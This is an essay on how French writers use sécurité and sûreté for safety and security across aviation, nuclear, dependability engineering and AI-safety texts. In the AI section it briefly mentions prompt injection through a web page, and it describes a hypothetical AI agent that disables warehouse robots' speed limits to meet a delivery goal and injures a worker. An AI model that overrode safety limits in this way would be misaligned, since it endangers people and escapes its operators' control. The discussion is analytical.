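French speakers were using sécurité for aviation safety well before Annex 17 existed. In December 1959 France and a group of African States founded an agency for air traffic services, the Agence pour la sécurité de la navigation aérienne en Afrique et à Madagascar. A year later six European States signed the treaty that created Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic. ICAO lists Eurocontrol's full French name as Organisation européenne pour la sécurité de la navigation aérienne. Air traffic control mainly exists to prevent collisions, so sécurité means safety in both names.

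The African agency is good evidence because its founders worked in French and did not translate its name from English. The French text of the 1963 Tokyo Convention, on offences on board aircraft, also uses sécurité where the English text has "safety".

Hijackings and bombings then became a much bigger problem, and ICAO's Assembly, the meeting of all its member States, began to pass resolutions on them. ICAO wrote Annex 17 to carry out two of these. In the annex's French foreword, resolution A17-10, from June 1970, concerns "spécifications et pratiques de sécurité", while resolution A18-10, from 1971, concerns the protection of "la sûreté du transport aérien civil international". The French noun changed between the two sessions, but the English foreword (ICAO, 2022) uses "security" in both titles.

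ICAO's Council adopted Annex 17 on 22 March 1974, with Sûreté in its French title, and the annex applied from 27 February 1975. The foreword that gives the old French titles is from the 2022 edition, so an editor could have changed them. That seems unlikely, since an editor updating the titles would presumably also have replaced sécurité in the 1970 title.

The foreword gives no reason for the change in the French noun, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is that airlines, airports and air traffic controllers already used sécurité for the prevention of accidents and now needed another word for protection against hijackers. If they had used sécurité for both, "mesures de sécurité" could have meant either de-icing the wings or searching the passengers. Sûreté was a convenient alternative because it already meant nearly the same thing in everyday French. It was also an old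 name for police forces, which may have made it seem suitable for protection against criminals, but this is a guess.

The dates are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. They do show that ICAO did not plan the two terms together, since sécurité was already in use for safety years before sûreté appeared in the 1971 resolution. The first French edition of ICAO's annex on safety management, *Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*, appeared in 2013, 39 years after the Council adopted Annex 17.

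### Unlawful acts against sécurité

The Montreal Convention looks like an exception to this usage. States signed it in September 1971, a few months after the Assembly had used sûreté in resolution A18-10. It deals with deliberate crimes such as placing a bomb on an aircraft, but its French title, as the European Commission gives it in the 2005 proposal, refers to the suppression of unlawful acts "dirigés contre la sécurité de l'aviation civile".

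The use of sécurité in this title is consistent, because it refers to the safety of flying, which an attack such as a bombing endangers. Sûreté is the protection meant to prevent such an attack. The English title, "Unlawful Acts against the Safety of Civil Aviation", also uses "safety", so it is unlikely that the French drafters had simply forgotten the new term.

ICAO still combines the nouns in this way in Annex 17. Sûreté is protection against acts of unlawful interference, which are acts that could compromise "la sécurité de l'aviation civile". Each State's main objective under the annex is "la sécurité" of passengers, crew, ground staff and the public. ICAO's French definitions for reporting such events describe an "incident de sûreté" as one that compromises or could compromise people's sécurité. Here sécurité means being unharmed, whatever the cause of the danger. This is a little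 broader than its sense in Annex 19, where it concerns risks from aviation activities themselves, but "safety" is still the right translation.

Shipping has a similar treaty. In 1988, less than three years after the hijacking of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*, States adopted a convention in Rome on unlawful acts "contre la sécurité de la navigation maritime". The English title again uses "Safety" for *sécurité*.

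English texts do not always distinguish "safety" from "security". The European Parliament's English summary of the 2008 regulation refers to unlawful acts that jeopardise the "security" of civil aviation, where ICAO's English definition has "safety". "Security" here has to mean the condition of being secure, but the regulation also uses the word for the measures that protect that condition. ICAO's wording is clearer because it uses different words for the condition and the protection.

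### Comparison with nuclear French

The table compares ICAO's terms with the two kinds of nuclear French.

| Meaning | ICAO | IAEA | French nuclear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | sécurité | sûreté | sûreté |
| Security | sûreté | sécurité | no separate noun |
| Both together | no single noun | no single noun | sécurité, which also includes radiation protection and civil protection |

The IAEA uses sûreté for safety and sécurité for security, while ICAO does the reverse. Compound terms follow the same pattern. Safety culture, the shared habits and attitudes that help an organisation to prevent accidents, is culture de sûreté in the IAEA's French, but ICAO (2024) calls it "culture de sécurité" in training slides on Annex 19. The "culture de la sûreté" that ICAO defines in Annex 17 is security culture, which includes habits such as challenging a stranger who is not wearing a badge.

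The two organisations' rules can apply to the same object. An airline carrying a package of radioactive medicine must prevent leaks, which the IAEA calls sûreté and ICAO calls sécurité. It must also prevent anyone from using the package as a weapon, which the IAEA calls sécurité and ICAO calls sûreté. A French instruction to improve "la sûreté du colis" (the sûreté of the package) could therefore mean a thicker container or a locked cage, depending on whether the writer used the IAEA's vocabulary or ICAO's.

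Nuclear and aviation texts swap the two nouns, but their definitions do not correspond exactly. The definitions reflect each industry's particular risks, such as the theft of nuclear material or the seizure of an aircraft. The IAEA also counts harm from radiation as a matter of sûreté whatever its cause, while ICAO's Annex 19 defines sécurité in terms of the risks of aviation activities.

Swapping sûreté and sécurité does not convert the terms of French nuclear law into those of aviation. Sûreté in the Environment Code corresponds to sécurité in aviation, but aviation's sûreté corresponds only to the part of the code's sécurité that deals with malicious acts. In nuclear law, sûreté is one part of sécurité. Swapping the words would make sécurité a part of sûreté in aviation, which would wrongly classify runway maintenance as protection against hijackers.

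## Engineering and computing usage

In computing, French speakers generally use sécurité for both safety and security. Sûreté appears mainly in the phrase sûreté de fonctionnement, which means dependability. French researchers and regulators already had this vocabulary when they began writing about the risks of AI.

### Sûreté de fonctionnement

Jean-Claude Laprie and his colleagues at LAAS, a public research laboratory in Toulouse, worked out much of the vocabulary. In *Fautes accidentelles et fautes intentionnelles*, Laprie and Deswarte define the sûreté de fonctionnement of a computer system as the property that lets its users place justified trust in the service it delivers. They take the definition from a book Laprie edited in 1992. A user can be a person or another machine, so a train's brakes are users of the computer that controls them.

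Sûreté de fonctionnement requires that users' trust in a system be justified. A badly designed signalling computer lacks this property, even if passengers have relied on it for years without a failure.

Laprie and Deswarte divide the property into four attributes:

- disponibilité (availability), being ready for use;
- fiabilité (reliability), delivering the service without interruption;
- sécurité-innocuité, avoiding catastrophic failures;
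- sécurité-confidentialité, preventing unauthorised access to information or tampering with it.

The attributes can conflict. A signalling computer that turns every signal red at the slightest sign of a fault improves sécurité-innocuité but reduces disponibilité, because the trains stop.

Other engineers use a slightly different list. *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (Schön, 2010) lists four components, abbreviated FDMS: fiabilité, disponibilité, maintenabilité and sécurité. Maintenabilité is the probability that engineers can repair a failed system within a given time. Laprie and Deswarte left it out because they saw it mainly as a way to achieve the other attributes, but *De la sûreté de fonctionnement à la résilience* (Laprie, 2008) includes it among six primary attributes.

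All these lists make sécurité a part of sûreté de fonctionnement. In French nuclear law, sûreté is instead a part of sécurité. Schön advises writers who want to be precise not to use sûreté on its own, because its meaning differs between nuclear engineering and the protection of public spaces.

The best English translation of sûreté de fonctionnement is "dependability". A 2019 introduction to the subject from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur has the English title *Operational reliability*, which is too narrow because reliability is only one attribute of dependability.

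In the terminology of Laprie's school, a faute (fault) causes an erreur (error), a wrong state inside the system. The error may lead to a défaillance (failure), which means the service no longer meets its specification. In Schön's example, a defect in a memory chip is the fault and a wrong bit in the memory is the error. If the defect affects a stored instruction, it has no effect until the computer runs that instruction. Engineers can try to prevent faults, remove them, design systems that tolerate them, or forecast how many remain and what effects they will have.

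### Splitting sécurité in two

Laprie and Deswarte knew that using sécurité for two different things was confusing, but explained in a footnote that they were following established usage. One alternative was to reserve sûreté for the absence of catastrophic failures and sécurité for the prevention of unauthorised access, which is close to the IAEA's pairing. They thought this would only partly solve the problem, because both nouns share the adjective sûr, so "un système sûr" would still be ambiguous. They therefore kept sécurité for both meanings and added a second noun to each, except where the context made it unnecessary.

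In sécurité-innocuité, innocuité means harmlessness, which suits the safety sense well. Confidentialité is a less obvious choice for the security sense. Laprie and Deswarte chose it because confidentiality is the most distinctive property of security, but sécurité-confidentialité also covers protection against tampering with information or blocking access to it. An attacker who locks a hospital out of its own records has breached its sécurité-confidentialité, even without reading them.

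Laprie's 2008 slides use a newer compound, sécurité-immunité, for the security sense. One slide has "Sécurité (-innocuité)" and another has "sécurité (-immunité)", so a reader who skips the brackets sees the same word for both senses.

Laprie and Deswarte define the compounds by what happens, which is a catastrophe in one case and unauthorised access or tampering in the other. The compounds therefore do not quite match the distinction between accidents and attacks. In the early 1970s, an accidental fault at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology displayed every user's name and password on every terminal on campus. This was a loss of sécurité-confidentialité because the system disclosed confidential information, even though nobody had attacked it.

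Schön uses the same two compounds but defines them by intent. He sorts computer faults by five criteria, including whether somebody meant to do harm. The criteria give 48 theoretical types of fault, and he considers eight of them relevant. Three of the eight are malicious: backdoors and logic bombs that a developer plants, viruses and worms, and other intrusions from outside. Schön defines sécurité confidentialité as the ability to avoid catastrophes from these three, and sécurité innocuité as the ability to avoid catastrophes from the other five.

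If a hacker made two trains collide, Schön's definitions would class the crash as a failure of sécurité confidentialité, even if no information had leaked. Under Laprie and Deswarte's definitions, it would also be a failure of sécurité-innocuité, because a collision is catastrophic whatever caused it. "Safety" and "security" are still the best translations of the compounds, but a translator should check which definition the writer is using.

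### Sécurité fonctionnelle and sécurité informatique

Technical standards also use sécurité for safety. Functional safety is sécurité fonctionnelle in French, as in the French title of IEC 61508, an international standard on the subject. The term refers to the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. One example is a light curtain, a row of beams that stops a press when somebody reaches into it.

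Engineers who work on self-driving cars follow the same usage. *Glossaire Safety & Validation* (Brini and Arnoux, 2021), a French-English glossary for automated vehicles, translates "de sécurité" as "fail safe". The term describes a system that can enter or stay in an état sûr (safe state) after a failure. As in ICAO's safety plan, sûr means safe although the noun for safety is sécurité. The glossary's French title uses the English word "Safety" instead of either French noun.

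A 2016 course on sûreté de fonctionnement from Institut Mines-Télécom, a group of French engineering schools, uses sûreté fonctionnelle for the parts and behaviours of a system that keep its functions from creating an unacceptable risk. Its example is a car's child lock, which it calls a "mécanisme de sécurité enfant", so both nouns describe the same device. Sûreté fonctionnelle is easy to confuse with sûreté de fonctionnement, which covers much more.

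The usual term for protection against hackers is sécurité informatique (computer security), often shortened to sécurité. Apvrille and Roudier, in *Améliorer la sécurité et la sûreté de fonctionnement par l'ingénierie de système*, use sécurité alone in this sense and treat sûreté de fonctionnement as a separate aim. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also uses sécurité for "security" outside computing. Its standard vocabulary *Sécurité et résilience* (2021) is titled *Security and resilience* in English.

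Some engineers use sécurité in its umbrella sense. Vallée's *Information security and safety for risk management*, the English version of a French article, defines a system's "safety" as the absence of events that could damage the system or its environment. The next sentence says that "security" covers both random and deliberate events. The French original probably uses sécurité in both sentences, with the same meaning.

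Some computing texts still use sûreté to mean safety. Kriaa (2016), a thesis on the computers that control industrial plants, uses sûreté for safety and sécurité for security in its French title. The IAEA pairs the words the same way, but the thesis covers dams, factories and electricity networks as well as nuclear plants.

Using one noun for both safety and security can hide a conflict between them. Kriaa gives the example of an exit door in a building with restricted access. Safety engineers want the door to open easily in a fire, while security engineers want it to stay locked against intruders. A French instruction to "renforcer la sécurité de la porte" could mean either. Kriaa also retells the story of a European luxury car that was unusually easy to steal. Its designers had programmed the doors to unlock if the car rolled over, which it detected from the weight on its roof, so thieves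 could open it by jumping on the roof.

### The SEMA framework

The English words also vary in meaning between industries. Kriaa notes that "safety" and "security" mean different things to electrical engineers and nuclear engineers. In power engineering, the "security" of a grid often means its ability to keep supplying customers after it loses a line, even when the cause is accidental, such as a storm.

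In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) reviewed existing definitions of the English words "safety" and "security" and found two main distinctions behind them, System-Environment and Malicious-Accidental, which give the framework its name.

One framework distinguishes security from safety by where a risk comes from and what it could harm, and by whether somebody meant to cause harm. As Karanikas (2018) summarises it in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security*, security risks are malicious, come from the environment and may affect the system, while safety risks are accidental, come from the system and may affect the environment.

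These are the typical cases, but the two distinctions can combine in other ways. Harm can pass from the environment to the system, from the system to the environment, or from one part of the system to another. In each case the cause can be accidental or malicious, which makes six combinations. The table gives an example of each for an industrial robot. The system is the robot, its controller and the technicians who maintain it, and the other workers are part of the environment.

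| Direction of harm | Accidental | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Environment to system | Lightning damages the controller | A hacker changes the robot's settings |
| System to environment | A sensor fails and the arm hits a worker | A technician programs the arm to hit a worker |
| Within the system | A software error makes the arm damage its own motor | A technician sabotages the controller |

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet deal with the ambiguous words by mapping definitions from the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks onto their framework. They found inconsistencies and overlaps. A writer who follows their approach can replace "security" with a description such as "malicious harm from outside the system", which readers in all three sectors would understand in the same way.

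The same method works for the French nouns. ICAO's sûreté and the IAEA's sécurité cover the malicious column, while sécurité in French nuclear law covers both columns. Laprie and Deswarte's sécurité-innocuité mostly covers the middle row rather than a column, because they classify a failure as catastrophic by its consequences for the environment.

### A hacked robot

Suppose a hacker gets into a factory robot's controller over the internet and raises the arm's speed limit. The arm then swings too fast and breaks a worker's wrist. The hack and the injury belong in different cells of the table. In the hack, malicious harm passes from the environment to the system, while in the injury, harm passes from the system to the environment, still with a malicious cause.

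A French report on a computer break-in that led to a broken wrist could call the break-in an incident de sécurité informatique and the injury the result of a failure of sécurité fonctionnelle. If the writer shortened both to "incident de sécurité", a translator would have to work out which event each mention referred to, because "security incident" would suit the break-in but would be an odd term for the injury.

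Each step also needs its own protection. A strong password or a separate network might have kept the hacker out. A light curtain that cuts the power when someone comes too close would protect the worker whether a hacker or a faulty sensor caused the danger. But if the light curtain works through the same controller, the hacker may be able to turn it off. The designers would then have to protect the safety device against attack. *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels* (Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues, 2012) uses the established term "security for safety" for this need to keep a system safe even under attack.

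Blanquart and colleagues also explain why engineers have trouble measuring safety and security on one scale. In civil aviation, the required rigour of development depends on how severe a failure would be, from level E for no effect on safety to level A for a catastrophe. The security levels they describe also run from E to A, but depend on how much a measure reduces the likelihood of a threat. A measure that lowers the likelihood three steps, from "frequent" to "extremely remote", gets level B. The actual likelihood also depends on the attackers' skills and motives, which the designers cannot control.

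Karanikas has two objections to the system-environment distinction. Attackers may already be inside the system, as when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984. Accidents can also start in the environment or do great damage to it, as at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. These are good objections to defining security as malicious harm from outside and safety as accidental harm from inside. They are weaker against the full set of combinations, which also includes malicious harm from inside, such as sabotage by a technician, and accidental harm from outside, such as a lightning strike.

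Karanikas points out that the result also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. If the injured worker counted as part of the system, the injury would move to the bottom row of the table, but the distinction between malicious and accidental causes would not change.

### AI and harm without an attacker

The two distinctions work well for attacks on AI systems, which French cybersecurity specialists often have in mind when they say sécurité de l'IA. If somebody hides instructions in a web page and an AI model follows them, the harm is malicious and passes from the environment to the system, as in the first step of the robot example.

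Misuse is harder to classify. Suppose a fraudster uses a voice-cloning model to imitate a victim's daughter. The fraudster is using the system maliciously to harm someone outside it. Nobody broke into the model, so there was no breach of sécurité informatique. The model also worked as designed, so there may have been no failure of sécurité fonctionnelle either.

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for Chinese technical vocabulary, reports a simpler rule from Bloomfield and Rushby's analysis of AI safety frameworks, in which safety is about the system harming its environment and security is about the environment harming the system. The fraud would then be a safety problem, although it is a security problem if the test is hostile intent. The paper proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* for security. Laprie and Deswarte had rejected a similar solution for French because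 of the adjective *sûr*.

Harm caused by a model's own behaviour is harder to classify. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as write text, to speed up warehouse deliveries. The agent turns off the robots' speed limit because it slows them down, and a robot arm breaks a worker's wrist. The injury is the same as in the hacking example, but no person meant to cause harm, so the event has to count as an accident.

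That column is a poor guide to prevention in this case. Cuoq (2012), in *Security and safety*, describes safety work as a struggle against "a harsh but neutral universe". Unlike a worn sensor, which does not look for a way round a light curtain, the agent found a way round an obstacle, and it might find another if the engineers restored the speed limit. Although there was no intruder, they would need some of the defences they use against intruders, such as restricted access to the controller.

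Karanikas suggests judging events by whether somebody intended the outcome, since many accidents begin with a deliberate action that turns out to be a mistake. By that test, the warehouse injury is a safety event if nobody, including the agent, intended it. The test is harder to apply to a model than to a person because it is unclear what would count as a model's intention. Investigators do not always apply it to people either. They treated the crash of Germanwings flight 9525 as a safety event although the co-pilot had caused it deliberately, which Karanikas finds strange.

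The warehouse case can also be described in Laprie's vocabulary. Laprie and Deswarte define a fault as the judged or supposed cause of an error, and they accept that where to stop looking for causes is partly arbitrary. In their view, every fault in a computer system is ultimately human, because people made the system. Investigators could therefore stop at the engineers who gave the agent control of the speed limit. The injury would then be a loss of sécurité-innocuité caused by a design fault.

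They also allow for deliberate choices made without hostile intent. A satellite designer may leave out radiation shielding, knowing that the computer could malfunction, because the extra weight would keep the satellite from taking off. A company that releases an AI model with known weaknesses makes a similar choice.

By 2008 Laprie counted undesirable emergent behaviour, which arises from large numbers of interactions, among the major classes of faults in vast computer networks. He thought engineers could not fully analyse or predict how such networks would behave before putting them into service. He was writing about online services and small connected devices, but this kind of fault does not require an attacker, so the category also applies to AI models.

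The definition of failure causes more trouble, because a défaillance occurs only when a service no longer meets its specification. If the agent's only instruction was to speed up deliveries, it met the specification, so the injury was not a défaillance. Laprie and Deswarte recognised that a specification can itself be faulty, often because it omits something, and that engineers can discover some requirements only by watching a system in use. Engineers can list most of a warehouse robot's dangerous movements in advance, but they cannot do the same for a general-purpose AI model, because people may use it for tasks its designers never considered.

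## How French texts translate AI safety

French writers translate "AI safety" as sécurité de l'IA or sûreté de l'IA, and sometimes use both in one document. AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from AI systems. The English term often includes harm from people who misuse those systems, so it is broader than "safety" in the nuclear and aviation industries. AI security is the protection of AI systems against attack, and some officials also use the term for protecting the public against hostile uses of AI.

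The most useful example is an international scientific report on the risks of AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Its French title changed between the interim and full versions.

### One report, two French titles

The French summary of the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, uses *sécurité* for "safety" in the report's title, *Rapport scientifique international sur la sécurité de l'IA avancée*. The report had contributions from 75 experts and covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide variety of tasks.

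Sécurité covers a lot in this summary. The experts expect harm both from AI that people use "avec malveillance" (maliciously) and from AI "en état de dérèglement" (malfunctioning). They sort the risks into three groups:

- malicious use, such as fraud, fake pornographic images, disinformation and hacking;
- malfunctions, such as biased decisions and a possible loss of control over AI systems;
- systemic risks, such as job losses, dependence on a few companies and rising energy use.

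Here, sécurité is an umbrella term, as in French nuclear law. Its meaning is slightly broader, since it includes job losses, which are neither accidents nor attacks.

The translator also used sécurité in ordinary phrases. Tests of AI models provide no "garantie de sécurité quantitative" (quantitative safety guarantee), and the world can benefit from AI "en toute sécurité" (safely) only if somebody manages the risks. The word for computer security is cybersécurité. The translator could use one noun for both safety and security because a reader of the summary rarely has to distinguish them.

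The full report, which involved 96 experts, followed in January 2025. The cover of its French summary, Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues' *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025), has sûreté in both the title and the subtitle. A running header on the same page still has the interim title, with sécurité, apparently by oversight.

Sécurité also remains in the phrase "en toute sécurité", which appears twice in the opening pages. This is probably deliberate, because the phrase is the usual French for "safely". An automatic replacement would have changed both this phrase and the header, so an editor probably made the changes by hand.

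The opening pages don't explain the change to sûreté, and the credits list the writers, advisers, reviewers and secretariat but no translator. The change may have been part of a general revision, since the 2025 summary was clearly translated with more attention to terminology. It uses the French phrases "passage à l'échelle" and "mise à l'échelle" for "scaling", which the 2024 translator left in English in quotation marks.

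One passage in the 2025 summary needed separate nouns for safety and security. After the writing ended on 5 December 2024, but before publication, Bengio added a note about o3, a new OpenAI model with much better test results. In it, he asks for urgent research into what these advances imply "en matière de sûreté et de sécurité", or "safety and security" in English. The translator followed IAEA usage, with sûreté for safety and sécurité for security.

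Sûreté has two meanings in the summary. On the cover, it applies to everything in the report, including scams, hacking and biological attacks. In Bengio's note, it presumably applies only to the risks that fall outside sécurité. The note mentions cyberattacks, biological attacks, jobs, loss of control and energy use, but Bengio does not assign any of them to either noun.

The French page of Bengio's website lists Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) under its English title, with an English abstract. French writers who cite it can keep that title or translate "safety" as either *sûreté* or *sécurité*. Keeping the English title is safer, because the two earlier French titles set a precedent for each noun.

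The 2025 summary lists the British AI Safety Institute in its secretariat and leaves the name in English. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the same body under its new name, the UK AI Security Institute. A French writer who had translated the old name as "Institut de sécurité de l'IA" could have kept the translation, and readers would not have noticed that the British government had replaced "safety" with "security". If the writer had chosen *sûreté* instead, they would have had to decide whether to switch to *sécurité*.

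### METR's machine translation

In 2025 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a sample framework that AI companies could adapt to explain how they would deal with catastrophic risks. METR based it mainly on the "Safety and Security" part of a draft EU code of practice for general-purpose AI. It used a large language model to translate the framework into French, under the title *Exemple de Cadre de Sécurité et de Sûreté*, and warns that the translation may contain errors.

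If the model kept the English word order, sécurité in the title translates "safety" and sûreté translates "security", as in aviation texts. The body of the text does not follow this pairing. From the summary to the instructions on serious incidents, sûreté appears only alongside sécurité, and sécurité alone can mean either safety or security.

The table gives some examples. The English equivalents are inferred from what each passage describes.

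| French phrase | What it refers to | English equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| mesures d'atténuation de sécurité, in the summary | filtering training data and monitoring what goes into and comes out of a model | safety mitigations |
| mesures d'atténuation de sécurité, in a later chapter | preventing unauthorised access to a model's weights | security mitigations |
| marges de sécurité | an allowance for uncertain risk measurements | safety margins |
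| dossier de sécurité | an argument, with evidence, that a model will not cause serious harm | safety case |
| équipe de sécurité | staff who watch for alerts and handle incidents | security team |
| recherche sur la sécurité | research that a model might sabotage | safety research |

The first two rows have the same French phrase. A model's weights are the numbers a company sets by training it, and anyone who copies them can run the model, so preventing their theft is a matter of security. Filtering and monitoring belong to AI safety in the wide English sense, because they are partly meant to stop people from misusing the model.

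Sometimes "sécurité" means both "safety" and "security" in the same phrase. Before a company lets a model automate much of its AI research, the template calls for a "dossier de sécurité" based on improved "sécurité", control and alignment (making a model's goals match what people intend). The "dossier de sécurité" is a safety case, but the second "sécurité" probably means "security", since control and alignment already cover much of what English writers call safety.

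Using both nouns does not remove the ambiguity either. One instruction calls for the company to list improved technical measures "de sécurité et/ou de sûreté" for use after a serious incident. Protection against theft would fall under sûreté in the aviation convention but under sécurité in the IAEA's. The chapter on theft, headed simply "Mesures de sécurité", does not settle the matter.

The translation also calls Bengio's report the "Rapport international sur la sécurité de l'IA", but the linked 2025 edition has sûreté on its French cover. A reader who searched for METR's version of the title might not find the official summary.

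The model probably used sécurité, the more common noun, whenever it translated "safety" or "security" separately, and used a second noun only to distinguish them when both appeared together. A hurried human translator could easily do the same.

### Institutes, campaigners and cybersecurity specialists

French texts also vary in what they call AI safety institutes, the public bodies that governments have set up to test advanced models. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, addressed part of its French recommendations for the 2025 Paris summit to "instituts ou réseaux de sécurité de l'IA". The Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, writes "Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA". Both phrases refer to the same kind of institute, but a reader who met them separately might think there were two kinds.

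The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French organisation that works on AI safety, uses sécurité in its name. The name stays in French even in English texts, such as a Paris Peace Forum (2025) page on a proposal for countries to develop advanced AI together. According to that page, Bengio and CeSIA both helped write the proposal. Bengio also chaired a report on sûreté de l'IA, which covers much the same subject as CeSIA's work.

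CeSIA does not always use sécurité for safety. Its article *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seat belts"), which defends the EU's AI rules, argues that aviation grew thanks to its "normes de sûreté", not in spite of them. In aviation French, normes de sûreté are rules about baggage screening and hijackers. CeSIA almost certainly meant the rules that keep aircraft from crashing, which are called normes de sécurité. The slip is understandable because the two nouns are near-synonyms in everyday French, but aviation distinguishes them strictly.

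Cybersecurity specialists use "sécurité de l'IA" differently from CeSIA. In a February 2026 white paper, Hub France IA, an association of AI organisations, and Campus Cyber, a centre for the French cybersecurity industry, use it to mean protection against attacks on AI systems, following the usual computing sense of sécurité. If a public agency advertised for an expert in sécurité de l'IA, someone who studies whether chatbots encourage self-harm and someone who studies how thieves steal model weights would both be right to apply.

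Inria, the French national institute for computer science, has a €13.5 million programme to evaluate "la sécurité et la fiabilité" of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a post on a French scientific news site. Sécurité and fiabilité (reliability) are both parts of sûreté de fonctionnement in Laprie's vocabulary, although it is unclear from the programme's description whether sécurité covers attacks.

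### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French presidency (the Élysée) published a declaration on advanced AI in English, as *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, and in French, as *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*. The French title uses only *sécurité* where the English has "safety and security".

In the first sentence of the declaration, the signatories want AI that is "safe, secure, useful" in English and "sûre, sécurisée, utile" in French. The drafters therefore had separate French words for "safe" and "secure". They may have left the second noun out of the title because they thought sécurité already covered both, or just to shorten it.

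The umbrella sense fits the contents, because none of the signatories' requests applies only to accidents or only to attacks. They call for common ways to evaluate advanced models, incident reporting by companies, and protection for citizens, businesses and institutions. The Élysée's press release on the same evening's meeting, *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), also uses sécurité alone when referring to the most advanced models.

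French officials had used *sécurité* broadly before. The French version of the February 2025 Paris AI summit statement calls for global reflection on "questions de sécurité", along with sustainable development, innovation and international law. A note at the top of the English version, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits the statement to civil uses of AI, so *sécurité* is unlikely to mean military security there. The list itself does not specify the kind of harm.

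In a France Diplomatie memo on France's position, the foreign ministry writes that AI raises important questions "en matière de sécurité et de sûreté", the reverse of the order in Bengio's note. If both phrases stand for "safety and security" in that order, the ministry follows the aviation pairing and Bengio's translator follows the IAEA's. But the ministry may have written the phrase directly in French, where either noun can come first, so the order is weak evidence of what each noun means.

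### Usage from 2024 to 2026

The table puts the dated texts in order. "Not clear" means that the wording fits safety, security or both.

| Date | Text | Origin of the French | Word for safety | Word for security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Summary of the interim report, *Rapport scientifique international sur la sécurité de l’IA avancée* | translation from English, translator unknown | sécurité | cybersécurité, for computers |
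| November 2024 | Recommendations by the Future of Life Institute | French edition, translator unknown | sécurité | no example |
| January 2025 | Summary of the full report, *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* | translation from English, translator unknown | sûreté, with sécurité in a header and in "en toute sécurité" | sécurité |
| 2025 | Sample framework by METR | translation from English by a large language model | sécurité | sécurité, with sûreté only in the pair |
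| February 2026 | White paper by Hub France IA and Campus Cyber | French text | no example | sécurité |
| Summer 2026 | Article on the EU's AI rules by CeSIA | French text | sûreté, for aviation rules | no example |
| October 2026 | Post on Inria's programme by LaLIST | French text | not clear; sécurité | not clear; sécurité |
| November 2026 | Paris Call, published by the Élysée | published together with the English | sécurité in the title | sécurité in the title |

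These texts are too few and too varied to show how common each noun is in French writing on AI, but they do rule out a simple change from sécurité to sûreté. The Inria programme and the Paris Call still used sécurité after Bengio's report adopted sûreté in January 2025. INESIA, which the French government launched that month, also has sécurité in its name.

The choice between sécurité and sûreté depends more on whether the writer had to distinguish safety from security than on how the text was translated. Sécurité appears both in METR's machine translation and in texts that French officials wrote themselves. Writers who needed only one noun mostly chose sécurité. Sûreté is more useful when "safety" and "security" occur together, though METR's translation and Bengio's note seem to give it opposite meanings.

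### Why sûr hides the choice

French writers can avoid choosing between the nouns by using the adjective sûr (sûre in the feminine). The day after the Paris Call, the Élysée published its *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), a charter for AI that is safer for children. "Plus sûre" is natural and clear in French, but it does not show whether the drafters would have called the subject sûreté or sécurité.

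French speakers use sûr as the adjective for both sûreté and sécurité, though it looks related only to sûreté. Sécurisé is closer to "secured" and suggests that somebody has added protection, such as locks on a building or encryption on a website. A chatbot that gives sensible advice about medicines is sûr, but few people would call it sécurisé for that reason. French therefore has no common adjective that means "safe" and clearly belongs to sécurité. Quebec's sécuritaire comes closest, but it is regional and just as ambiguous.

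The Paris Call uses "sûre" for "safe" in its opening and "adoption sûre" for "safe adoption" in the next paragraph, but its title has sécurité rather than sûreté, the noun that matches the adjective. ICAO's French has the same mismatch between adjective and noun.

The adjective "sûr" can also leave unclear which kind of harm the writer means. Children might come to harm by accident, when a chatbot gives them bad advice, or through a deliberate hostile act, when an adult uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of them. "Une IA plus sûre pour les enfants" covers both, as does "safer for children" in English. This vagueness is useful in the title of a charter, but an engineer who has to list specific protections needs to know which harm the writer means.

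*Sûr* can also mean "certain" or "dependable", as in *une source sûre*, a source that people can trust. *Une IA sûre* can therefore suggest a system whose answers are reliable. Reliability is only part of AI safety, because a model that answered every question accurately would also explain how to make a nerve agent.

Laprie and Deswarte's objection to reserving one noun for each meaning also applies to AI texts. Even if a translator uses sûreté for safety and sécurité for security throughout a text, "un modèle sûr" could still mean a safe model or a secure one. The only remedy is to replace the adjective where the distinction matters, for example with "un modèle qui résiste aux attaques" (a model that resists attacks).

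### Official terminology

Translators would normally look to official term lists for a rule, and both France and Quebec have published lists for AI. France's *50 termes clés de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), from the Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française, collects terms and definitions published in the Journal officiel. The words on its cover concern data and techniques. They include jeton textuel (token, a piece of text that a model processes), moissonnage (harvesting data) and transformeur (transformer, a common type of neural network).

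In Quebec, the Office québécois de la langue française presented an updated and expanded AI vocabulary on 7 May 2026, with contributions from Jean-François Lalonde, a professor at Université Laval. According to Université Laval's *Nommer l'IA en français pour mieux la comprendre, l'encadrer et innover* (2026), French terminology matters partly because it helps people regulate the technology. A clear rule for sûreté and sécurité would help with this, since a regulation requiring "des mesures de sécurité" could mean protection against accidents, thieves or both.

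Neither list has standardized usage. The Paris Call, published after both, still uses one noun in French where the English version has two.

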